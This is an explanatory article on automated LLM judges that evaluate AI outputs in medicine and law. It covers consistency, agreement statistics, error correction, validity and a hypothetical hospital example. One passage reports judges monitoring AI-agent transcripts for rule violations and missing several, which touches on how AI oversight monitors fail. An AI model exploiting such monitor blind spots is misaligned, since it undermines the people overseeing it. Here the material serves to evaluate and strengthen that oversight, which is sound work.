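# Trust and accountability when automated judges evaluate AI outputs in sensitive domains

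## What automated judges do in medicine, law and other sensitive fields

An automated judge is an AI model that scores, compares, passes or blocks the output of an AI system. Most automated judges are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually call this technique "LLM-as-a-judge". The judged system is the system whose output the judge evaluates. Both can run on the same underlying model.

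AI systems now draft clinical notes, answer questions about contracts and reply to people in distress. In fields where a mistake can injure a patient or lose a case, physicians, lawyers and other trained experts have traditionally judged whether such output is good enough. Automated judges now do part of this work, which raises the questions of how far people should rely on their verdicts and who is accountable when those verdicts are wrong.

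### What a judge receives and returns

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical judge, tested at the Mayo Clinic on an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. For each exchange, the judge received the patient's question, the assistant's answer, the type of operation, excerpts from approved medical guidance, and instructions that turned the physicians' rubric of defined criteria into a sequence of decisions. The judge first decided whether the question fell within the assistant's remit. If it did, the judge assessed whether the answer was accurate, complete and safe; if not, it checked whether the assistant had properly declined. It then returned a structured record with its reasons, the guideline it relied on, the severity of any safety concern, its level of confidence and one of four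 labels.

Other judges also receive a reference answer, a text that experts accept as correct, and compare the output with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a trial of this method in law. AI models took the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber under the same rules as human candidates, and the researchers compared an automated judge's assessment with that of the real examining committee. They concluded that the method can have unwanted outcomes in legal work.

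A reference answer also has to be written in advance, and in daily practice one seldom exists. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a judge that doesn't need one. The judge receives a legal document, a question about it and an AI system's answer. It splits the answer into separate pieces of information, called Legal Data Points, and evaluates each one, imitating the way lawyers review a text.

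A judge's verdict may be a score, a preference between two outputs, or a pass or fail. Many judges add a written justification. The one in *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for AI help with legal briefs, returns a score from 1 (ineffective) to 5 (exemplary) and explains it. An explanation gives a reader something to contest, but it can be fluent and wrong. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had several models grade AI-written summaries of patient records. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, praised one summary's "excellent synthesis of information" and gave it 5 out of 5 on that criterion, while the physicians' median score was 2.

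### Scoring one output, comparing two, dividing the work

The simplest judge scores one output at a time. *Judging AI with AI*, a 2025 primer from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), gives a small example from finance. A judge and a human expert each rated the same one hundred chatbot answers as irrelevant, somewhat relevant or highly relevant. The judge matched the expert's rating on 27 of the 30 answers the expert called irrelevant, 9 of the 17 called somewhat relevant and 44 of the 53 called highly relevant. LSEG advised rewriting the instructions or dropping the middle category. One expert is a weak standard, as the primer acknowledges, but the example shows that the choice of scale affects how well a judge performs, even when the model stays the same.

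A judge can instead read two outputs side by side and return a preference or a tie. This suits a choice between an old and a new version of a system, but it takes more work as the number of systems grows. Ranking ten systems by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per question, while scoring each system separately takes ten verdicts. A preference also doesn't show whether the better output is good enough to use. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges performed the same head-to-head comparisons as clinical specialists. The judges and specialists generally picked the same best tool but ranked the others differently.

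Several models can also share the work, and the literature distinguishes two ways of doing this. In an ensemble, or jury, each model judges alone, and a majority vote or an average combines the verdicts. In a multi-agent design, the models take on roles and read one another's contributions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a jury of ten models that checks whether an AI-written discharge summary contains the key facts that clinicians have specified in advance. DialogGuard, a system for checking the psychological safety of chatbot conversations, uses a multi-agent design. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent argues that a reply is risky, another argues that it is safe, and an impartial third combines the arguments into a verdict.

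Using more models does not necessarily make a better judge. Croxford and colleagues tested single models and panels on the same summaries, and the best panel agreed with the physicians slightly less closely than the best single model. On one summary, the single model flagged an event out of sequence and gave 3 for organisation, matching the physicians' median. Two agents running on that same model described the chronology as clear and each gave 5, and the coordinating agent adopted that score because they agreed.

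### Why expert review does not scale

In the study by Croxford and colleagues, physicians took about 600 seconds to evaluate one summary. The best automated judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. At those rates, a thousand summaries would take physicians about 167 hours, while the judge would need about six hours of computing and 50 dollars. A hospital that adopts AI drafting to save its physicians time would lose much of that saving if the physicians then had to evaluate every draft this way.

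Cheaper automatic measures existed before LLM judges. The best known count how many words an output shares with a reference text, so a summary with the wrong dose can score almost as well as one with the right dose. Croxford and colleagues found in earlier work that such measures correlate poorly with physicians' evaluations.

Hired experts are expensive, and their ratings can also be unreliable. *BriefMe* had legal experts rate the same texts as its automated judge, but some of their written justifications were generic or irrelevant, and the research team suspected that raters had used AI tools. The team relied instead on one of its own qualified members, who reviewed both the experts' and the judge's ratings.

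Automated judging still needs experts. The times and costs above exclude the work of checking the judge, for which Croxford and colleagues relied on seven physicians' scores. At the Mayo Clinic, two physicians independently classified every exchange in the test, and a third could help settle disagreements. Researchers use expert verdicts like these as the reference standard for checking the judge's verdicts. The judge then saves experts from having to read all later outputs, but this is justified only if it does as well on those as it did on the sample.

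### Three uses of a verdict

Studies often report automated judges' verdicts as totals, so readers don't see the individual verdicts. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines how AI systems respond to a clinician's opinion. It used LLM judges to label, among other things, whether a clinician's argument had caused a model to change its diagnosis, because manual annotation would have been costly and hard to scale. One clinician evaluated the judges.

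A judge can also act as a gate that releases or blocks an output. Many of these gates are not called judges. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, point to safety filters that suppress certain answers and to components that select which documents a medical chatbot may use. They call these "hidden judges" because the components evaluate clinical content without anyone validating them as evaluators.

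The remaining use is monitoring a running service. The judge reads outputs as they accumulate, and staff look for a change. Collaco and colleagues propose this use for their judge, with physicians still handling uncertain or safety-sensitive exchanges. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also recommends its jury for continuous safety monitoring. At the Mayo Clinic, this use remains a proposal, since the judge evaluated past exchanges and did not affect anyone's care.

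The same judge can be good enough for one use and too weak for another, as the Mayo figures show. Across 1,285 exchanges from 112 patients, the physicians found 72.2% of the assistant's responses correct, and the judge found 71.1% correct. That is close enough for reporting the overall rate. But the judge had marked 50 correct responses as incorrect and 35 incorrect responses as correct, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the total. If the judge had been used to decide which responses reached patients, it would have held back the 50 correct ones and sent the 35 incorrect ones.

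### How far healthcare has adopted them

The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues is the most detailed count of how researchers use and check automated judges in healthcare. It is a scoping review, which maps the research in a field without pooling the results into one estimate. The team searched six databases for English-language work from January 2020 to January 2026 and had 11,727 records after removing duplicates. A keyword filter removed all but 721 before the team read any titles or abstracts, and 33 of the remaining studies were eligible. The team found 16 more through citation tracking and a search of preprints and proceedings. Of the 49 studies in total, 36 appeared in 2025 or later.

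| What the review counted | Studies out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Judge evaluates or benchmarks a system | 37 |
| Judge works inside a multi-agent system | 9 |
| Judge's scores train another model | 3 |
| Judge from OpenAI's GPT family | 36 |
| GPT family as the only judge | 27 |
| Judge without medical specialisation | 43 |
| No human validator | 13 |
| 1 to 4 human validators | 21 |
| 5 to 19 human validators | 10 |
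| 20 or more human validators | 5 |
| No bias test of any kind | 36 |
| Prototype or demonstration | 4 |
| In production | 1 |

The studies did little to check their judges. Among the 36 studies with any human involvement, the median number of validators was three. Roughly three studies in four did not test for bias, meaning whether something irrelevant, such as the order or length of the answers, shifts the judge's score. No study examined whether a judge stayed consistent over time, or whether it had the patient's own history and used it properly. Without that history, a recommendation that is right for most people but dangerous for this patient looks fine. The paper gives contradictory counts of the studies that examined fairness between demographic groups, with one in its results and none in its closing list of research needs.

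The reliance on one family of models matters because the results of a study with a single GPT judge may depend on the choice of judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that three leading proprietary judges disagreed with physicians and with one another when they scored the same responses against the same rubric. *AI Consilium* (2026) cautiously concludes that an LLM judge needs to be checked against physicians separately for each criterion.

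The 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review are only a sample of the field, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The other 2026 review, by Li and colleagues at a different group of universities, searched for "LLM-as-a-judge" and its variants and included 134 studies published up to the end of February 2026. Even without the 46 studies from the last two months of that period, it has 88, far more than 49. OpenAI models dominate in both reviews, and served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies in the larger one. That review also found 18 studies in mental and behavioural health, where judges rate empathy and cultural sensitivity as well as correctness.

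Among the published systems, the only one in production answers questions from a genetics knowledge base, which is far removed from direct patient care. However, vendors already sell tools for judging clinical documentation, and the MedJUDGE review concludes that practical use substantially exceeds what the literature records, while vendors rarely disclose how they validated their products. To address these gaps, the review proposes the MedJUDGE framework, which includes a model of how judges' errors combine and a set of accountability requirements.

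### A hospital and the parties around it

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system drafts a discharge summary from each patient's record, to be sent to the patient's family doctor when the patient goes home. The summary covers the diagnosis, the treatment, the medicines to continue or stop and the test results still to come. An automated judge receives the record, the draft and a rubric written by the hospital's physicians, and returns a pass or a flag, with a reason. The ward physician skims and signs drafts that pass, and a physician checks flagged drafts against the record line by line.

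Here, the judge is used in all three ways. It is a soft gate, because a physician signs every draft and the verdict affects only how carefully that physician reads it. It is also a monitor, because the hospital tracks the share of flagged drafts from month to month. Third, the company that sells the judge prints the judge's agreement with physicians in a brochure.

Suppose doctors on the ward stopped a patient's blood thinner because of a bleed, and the draft leaves this out. The text reads well, and everything in it is true. If the judge passes the draft and the ward physician misses the omission, the family doctor may renew the prescription.

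Several parties have a stake in that verdict. The developer is the company that built the judge; another developer may have built the drafting system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses both. The ward physician and the family doctor are professional users, who act on the output and have their own professional duties. The patient is the affected person, whose care depends on a judged output and who may never learn that a judge was involved. A regulator sets and enforces the rules for supplying such products to hospitals. An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests AI systems or checks the developer's tests.

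In practice, one organisation can hold several of these roles. The researchers who built the Mayo Clinic's judge also tested it, and they all worked for the clinic, whose patients use the assistant. The assistant and the judge ran on the same Google model. In the invented hospital, the roles are separate and each party has different information. The company has the test results, the hospital has the monthly flags, and the ward physician sees a draft marked "pass" and has a few minutes to read it.

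## What it means to call a judge reliable

The company that sells the hospital its judge calls it reliable and cites a figure for its agreement with physicians. "Reliable" can refer to at least four properties. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it rereads an output. It agrees with experts if its verdicts match the reference standard. It is accurate on each kind of error if it flags faulty outputs and passes sound ones. It is valid if its verdicts measure the quality people think they measure. A judge can have any of these properties without having the next.

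Researchers don't all use these words the same way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, divides reliability into four components of its own. It measures one of them, "judgment validity", by accuracy and two statistics for how closely the judge's labels track existing ones, which is agreement under the definitions above. A buyer who sees "validated" in a brochure therefore needs to find out what the seller measured.

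### Consistency

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, even when it is set to always pick the most likely next word. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested how much this affects judges. The study, from the business software company Workday, used two simulated personnel tools, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote statements of an employee's career goals. Four models produced 320 texts in total. The same models then judged each text against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review stayed within 200 words or had a constructive tone. Each model judged the full set of texts 90 times, for a total of 115,200 judgments.

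The judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time, but their justifications varied far more. Shergadwala grouped each judge's justifications by meaning and measured the share that fell into the largest group. That share was 92% for whether a career statement mentioned at least two of the employee's skills, 35% for whether the statement felt action-oriented, and 19% for the word limit on reviews.

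Some of this variation is harmless. Two runs may cite different words as evidence of an action-oriented tone, and both may be good evidence. But a text has only one correct word count, so most of the judges' counts must have been wrong. The verdict can still be right, since 185 and 192 words are both under 200. Shergadwala recommends leaving checks like word counts to ordinary code, and calls the pattern a trap because an auditor who sees steady verdicts has no cause to look at the reasons. In the hospital, a judge like this might flag the same draft on every run but send the physician to a different line of the record each time.

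A judge can also give the same verdict every time it is asked the same question, yet contradict itself when the question is asked differently. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare the same answers in pairs. When the judge was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, the scores conflicted with the comparisons for 23.32% of pairs. The comparisons also conflicted with one another in 15.22% of sets of five answers. For example, a judge might prefer answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

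Wang and colleagues reduced both figures without retraining the model. Their method, TrustJudge, has the model score each answer out of 100, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For comparisons, it presents the two answers in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome. Conflicts between scores and comparisons fell to 14.89%, and contradictory sets of five to 4.40%. Part of the first improvement comes from counting a conflict whenever the judge gives two answers equal scores but prefers one of them, because a finer scale produces far fewer ties than a five-point scale.

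The number of contradictory sets fell by about 70%, but the share of comparisons that matched the human-verified order rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%, so most of the judge's mistakes remained.

### Agreement with experts

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than human experts do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a judge could be perfectly consistent, and its scores would correlate closely with the experts' scores, at 0.95 in the example. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a constant gap doesn't affect it. But the judge would often give a different score from the experts, and its chance-corrected agreement with them would be only 0.45.

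Han and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA looked for this problem in 54 models. Each model judged 1,994 answers against reference answers. The questions came from six collections, including technical support queries and company documents. Three trained annotators also scored each answer, and 36 of the models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average.

The team then computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, between each judge and each annotator. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. A judge counted as human-like if its average was within one standard deviation of the annotators', and 23 judges met this standard. Another four agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. In total, 27 of the 36 judges with a high correlation also passed the test of agreement.

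Han and colleagues call the top four judges "super-consistent", by which they mean agreement with people, not giving the same verdict each time. They leave open whether these judges are more accurate than a single annotator or ignore distinctions that annotators have good reason to draw. The line between passing and failing is also less firm than the counts suggest. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 and Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754, because the team recalculated the standard for each group of raters. None of the six collections was medical or legal, so a pass is weak evidence that a model can reliably judge discharge summaries.

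### Ten thousand discharge summaries

Agreement can be high even when a judge misses every fault. Suppose the hospital's drafting system produces 10,000 summaries and 500 are faulty, so the base rate, the share of outputs that are faulty, is 5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of faulty summaries, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of sound ones. Suppose also, for now, that the physicians' verdicts are always right.

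| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Judge passes | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The judge and the physicians agree on 400 faulty and 9,025 sound summaries, which is 94.25% of the total. A judge that passed every summary without reading it would be wrong only about the 500 faulty ones, so it would agree with the physicians on 95% and score higher on the measure the company's brochure reports.

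The people who use the verdicts need different figures. Physicians who open flagged drafts find a fault in 400 of 875, or 46%. Ward physicians who sign passed drafts sign 100 faulty ones out of 9,125, or about 1.1%. Both figures depend on the base rate as well as on the judge. If 20% of summaries were faulty, 80% of the drafts the same judge flagged would be faulty, but so would 5% of the drafts it passed.

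Cohen's kappa exposes the judge that passes everything. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to its own rate of flags. The judge flags 8.75% of summaries and the physicians find 5% faulty. If these verdicts were unrelated, both would call a summary faulty in 0.0875 × 0.05 = 0.44% of cases, and both would call it sound in 0.9125 × 0.95 = 86.69%. Chance agreement is therefore about 87.1%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the judge covers:

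kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9425 − 0.87125) / (1 − 0.87125) = 0.55

For the judge that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. On a scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which researchers still use, a kappa of 0.55 counts as "moderate" agreement.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the base rate. If the company tested the same judge on a set in which half the summaries were faulty, raw agreement would fall to 87.5% while kappa would rise to 0.75, which counts as "substantial". The effect also appears in real data from the Mayo Clinic's judge of patient questions. Its error counts imply a sensitivity of about 90%, a specificity of about 95% and a raw agreement of 93.4%, slightly below the invented hospital's. Yet its kappa works out at 0.84, partly because it catches more of the errors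 and partly because 28% of the responses were incorrect.

Shergadwala met the same weakness when measuring consistency. On one question the judges repeated their verdicts 99.80% of the time, but a version of kappa for repeated ratings was only 0.523 because nearly all the verdicts were the same. Shergadwala so preferred Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes raters agree by chance only when they are uncertain. AC1 is a sensible measure of whether a judge repeats itself, but a poor measure of whether it finds rare faults. On the hospital's figures, AC1 is 0.93 for the real judge and 0.95 for the judge that passes everything.

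No single statistic can replace the four numbers in the table. A reader who knows the sensitivity, specificity and base rate can work out all the others.

### From the flag rate to the fault rate

The hospital also uses the judge as a monitor. In the table, the judge flags 8.75% of summaries, but only 5% are faulty. Someone who reads the flag rate as the fault rate would overstate the fault rate by 75%.

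The flag rate combines the faulty summaries that the judge catches with the sound ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

The hospital knows the flag rate and wants the base rate. Solving for it gives:

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the hospital's figures, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, the true 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for tests that screen people for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges. That paper defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so its sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to the ones used here.

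This judge's flag rate overstates the fault rate when fewer than 20% of summaries are faulty and understates it when more are. It also understates changes in the fault rate. If the fault rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the flag rate would rise by less than half, from 8.75% to 12.5%. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 100%, the judge would flag faulty and sound summaries equally often. The formula would then divide by zero, and the flags would contain no information about faults.

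The hospital doesn't know its judge's true sensitivity and specificity. It has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of cases with expert verdicts, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the inferred fault rate. The same flag rate of 8.75% would mean that 1.0% of summaries were faulty if the true specificity were 92%, but 7.5% if it were 97%.

Lee and colleagues provide a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Its core, in the hospital's terms, is the variance of the corrected rate:

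variance = [F(1 − F)/n + b² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here F is the flag rate among n summaries, b is the corrected base rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which physicians estimated from m₁ faulty and m₀ sound summaries. The first term shrinks as the judge evaluates more summaries, but the other two shrink only when physicians review more. Dividing by the square of Se + Sp − 1 increases all three terms when the judge is weak.

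Suppose physicians check 100 faulty and 100 sound summaries and find that the judge classified 80% of the faulty ones and 95% of the sound ones correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the fault rate then runs from zero to roughly 10%, even though the judge has read 10,000 summaries. Nearly all of that width comes from the specificity estimate, because most summaries are sound and a small error in the estimate affects thousands of verdicts. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot sample, followed by more expert checks on whichever kind of case contributes most to the uncertainty. Checking 1,000 sound summaries instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 3% to 7%.

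Ignoring a judge's errors gives worse results than correcting for them. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times for each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Confidence intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

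The correction still works when the base rate differs between the calibration set and daily use, so the hospital may collect as many faulty cases for calibration as it likes. But it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new drafting system that makes subtler mistakes would break that assumption, and the formula's result would not show it.

Physicians could instead read 200 summaries chosen at random and report the share with faults. If the true rate were 5%, their interval would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points, narrower than the interval from the judge and 200 calibration cases. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge improves most on direct human review when about half the outputs are faulty and the judge is accurate. They assessed seven judges with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to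 improve on direct review. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

So if the hospital wanted to know only the fault rate, it would do better without this judge. The judge is useful for finding individual faults. Physicians who read the 875 drafts it flagged find 400 faulty ones, while physicians who read 875 drafts at random would find about 44.

### Making faults on purpose

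At a base rate of 5%, physicians have to read about 2,000 summaries to find 100 faulty ones. Testers can instead take outputs with known verdicts and alter them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organisation RAND that does this. A language model rewrites each output so that the correct verdict either reverses or stays the same. Changes that should make no difference include extra spaces, a paraphrase, and a longer or shorter version with the same content. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered text. The software also submits identical copies to the judge to test whether its verdicts are consistent.

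Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four sets of material: answers to requests that threaten public safety, answers to other harmful requests, school essays, and transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks with harmful aims. No judge did well on all four sets. The cheapest, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest average on both sets of answers. All four judges did worse on the essays, which they scored from 1 to 6, than on material that needed a yes or no.

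Two judges were equally accurate on the agent transcripts but made different errors. The team prepared 16 transcripts that broke the rules and 16 that complied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly, or 81%. Claude missed five violations and wrongly flagged one compliant transcript, while Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four compliant transcripts. A hospital that fears missed faults would prefer Gemini's pattern of errors, and one whose physicians have no time for false alarms would prefer Claude's.

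With 16 cases of each type, that difference could easily be chance. The other tests used about ten items each, and a result of five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Dev and colleagues also counted a score as right if it matched the expected one, so a judge can do badly on a spacing test because it was already wrong before the spacing changed. These limits make the harness more useful as a method than as a ranking of these four models.

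### Validity

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a judge reproduces the reference standard. If the standard leaves out something important, a judge can score perfectly on both and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital's rubric covers only whether the record supports every statement in the draft. The summary that omits the stopped blood thinner contains no false statement, so physicians applying the rubric mark it sound. The judge passes it too, which counts as a correct verdict in every figure so far.

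*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a mismatch of this kind in a study of AI agents that work in teams. The study was meant to count agents' false claims, but its judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent that reported a teammate's mistake could therefore have that mistake counted against it. The problem recurred when the researchers scored three capable judges' labels in the original way. A better model would not have helped, because the judge was applying the wrong criterion. The errors biased the result instead of averaging out, because they were related to the difference between teams that the study was comparing.

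*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes validity testable. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. These conditions are independent. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict meets the first perfectly but fails the second completely.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more forceful, such as by removing "may". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict and which were harmless. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it ignored at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it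 after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Their detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for widened claims than for more forceful ones.

These figures come from scientific claims and don't carry over to clinical notes, but the same kind of edit occurs there. A draft that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" changes the diagnosis by dropping one word. Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the second condition for judges before, but Dev and colleagues had done something close to it earlier that year. In their public safety material, they rewrote answers so that the correct verdict reversed, and the four judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time on average. Their changes were blatant, whereas Chen and colleagues made the smallest edit needed.

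### The objection from measurement theory

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted automated judges before establishing their validity or reliability. They draw on measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure abstract things such as democracy. The theory separates the broad idea from the exact definition a researcher adopts, the procedure that produces scores, and the scores themselves. In the hospital, the idea is a good discharge summary, the definition is a list of what one must contain, the procedure is the rubric together with the judge, and the score is a pass or a flag. Random error makes a judge less reliable because its scores vary from one run to the next. Systematic error pushes scores in one direction, which makes them less valid, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove it.

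Studies of judges usually show that a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues' main argument is that this supports the judge's validity only if the human scores are themselves valid, which they doubt. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-written text, which found vague instructions, missing definitions and little agreement on what evaluators should measure.

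One example is SummEval, a widely used set of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. Three later papers used the ratings to test automated judges. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a disorder of speech. The third gave the judge no definition. All three could report a correlation with human ratings of fluency, even though the judges had received different tasks from one another and from the raters.

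Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Separate scores for each criterion may therefore reflect one general impression. Chen and colleagues give another reason to distrust agreement with existing labels. In five public test sets, simple predictors given only surface features of two answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. Part of a judge's agreement with such labels could also come from surface features.

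The best reply is that most of this is right but does not rule out automated judges. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, and they call for stricter evaluation rather than for abandoning judges. *LLJ Cards* (2026) tries to provide that evaluation through a set of questions that people who use a judge should answer. It counts a measurement as valid when the scores can be interpreted in terms of the concept as the user has defined it. Validity in this sense is a claim about one judge and one criterion. The hospital can test that claim by stating that leaving out a stopped medicine is a fault, removing such entries from sound summaries, and counting how many of the altered summaries the judge flags.

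The objection also applies to human evaluation, since the studies with vague instructions and missing definitions in that twenty-year review used human raters. A hospital that stopped using its automated judge would still depend on physicians applying the same rubric. If the judge's errors are stable, the hospital can at least measure and correct for them.

But Lee and colleagues' correction relies on human verdicts being correct, which Chehbouni and colleagues dispute. The corrected 5% is the share of summaries that the physicians would have called faulty. If their rubric doesn't count omissions, neither does the corrected figure, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

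Testing the judge on summaries with deliberate omissions avoids part of this problem, because the hospital knows what it removed and doesn't need a physician's opinion to establish the fault. But these tests cover only the faults that someone thought of. To find the others, the hospital would have to check what happened after the verdicts, for example whether family doctors renewed medicines that the ward had stopped and, where they did, how often the judge had passed the summary they relied on.

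## When the experts disagree

The company that sells the hospital its judge has another claim to offer: the judge agrees with physicians as often as physicians agree with one another. Many studies use this comparison to justify replacing expert reviewers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts' verdicts are the best available standard for this kind of output.
2. The judge agrees with experts as often as experts agree with one another.
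3. The judge may therefore stand in for an expert.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that two raters with the same level of agreement are interchangeable. The figures supporting the claim of equal agreement are weaker than they look.

### HealthBench and MedHELM

OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of AI systems' health advice, with 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations and physician-written rubrics. The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues reports that agreement, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between model and physician and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. Macro F1, where 1 is perfect, scores each type of verdict separately and averages the results, so a rater can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

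The two ranges are nearly the same. The review concludes that legitimate disagreement among experts limits what judges can achieve, but it limits only their measured agreement with the physicians. Even a judge that was always right would lose points whenever the physicians were wrong.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 35 tests of medical tasks. A jury of three models scores the free-text answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury, 20 clinicians scored 56 outputs, with at least two clinicians scoring each. Measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury agreed with the clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another, which the paper describes as "establishing its validity as a stand-in for clinician raters".

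| ICC with clinicians' scores | All 56 outputs | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore, similarity of meaning to a reference text | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L, overlap of words with a reference text | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The table gives little support to that conclusion. On clinical notes, the material closest to discharge summaries, the jury did worse than the clinicians and worse than a count of shared words. Over all 56 outputs, BERTScore also did better than the clinicians, yet few people would accept it as a substitute for a physician. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69.

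The comparison also favours the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the average of the clinicians' scores, but compared clinicians with one another in pairs. An average contains less individual noise than one person's scores, so it is easier to agree with. If clinicians' errors are independent and equally large, a rater as good as one clinician would reach an ICC of about 0.50 against the average of two, slightly above the jury's 0.47.

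### Ten physicians and nine judges in Germany

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, avoided this problem. They took 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use, and had five models answer each one. Physicians marked every answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Ten physicians rated the answers to a core of 200 questions. Nine models then served as judges, doing the same task as the physicians.

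On the core questions, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average rose to 0.709. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, slightly below the physicians' average. If the judges had been compared with the pairwise average of 0.612 instead, Gemini would have seemed clearly better than the physicians, and GPT-5.4 Mini, at 0.616, would have seemed barely better.

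This is better evidence than MedHELM's, but for an easier task. The answers were single words or short terms, and both the physicians and the judges had the flashcard's reference answer. Some of their agreement may come from that shared answer, which a judge of discharge summaries wouldn't have. Philipp and colleagues also caution that overlapping confidence intervals don't show that a judge and a physician are equivalent.

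The judges differed most from the physicians in how they used abstention. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, did not abstain on any of the 19,000 answers, and five other judges abstained on about 0.5% or less. Yet Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about one core answer in eight, so it would have done better to abstain on some answers.

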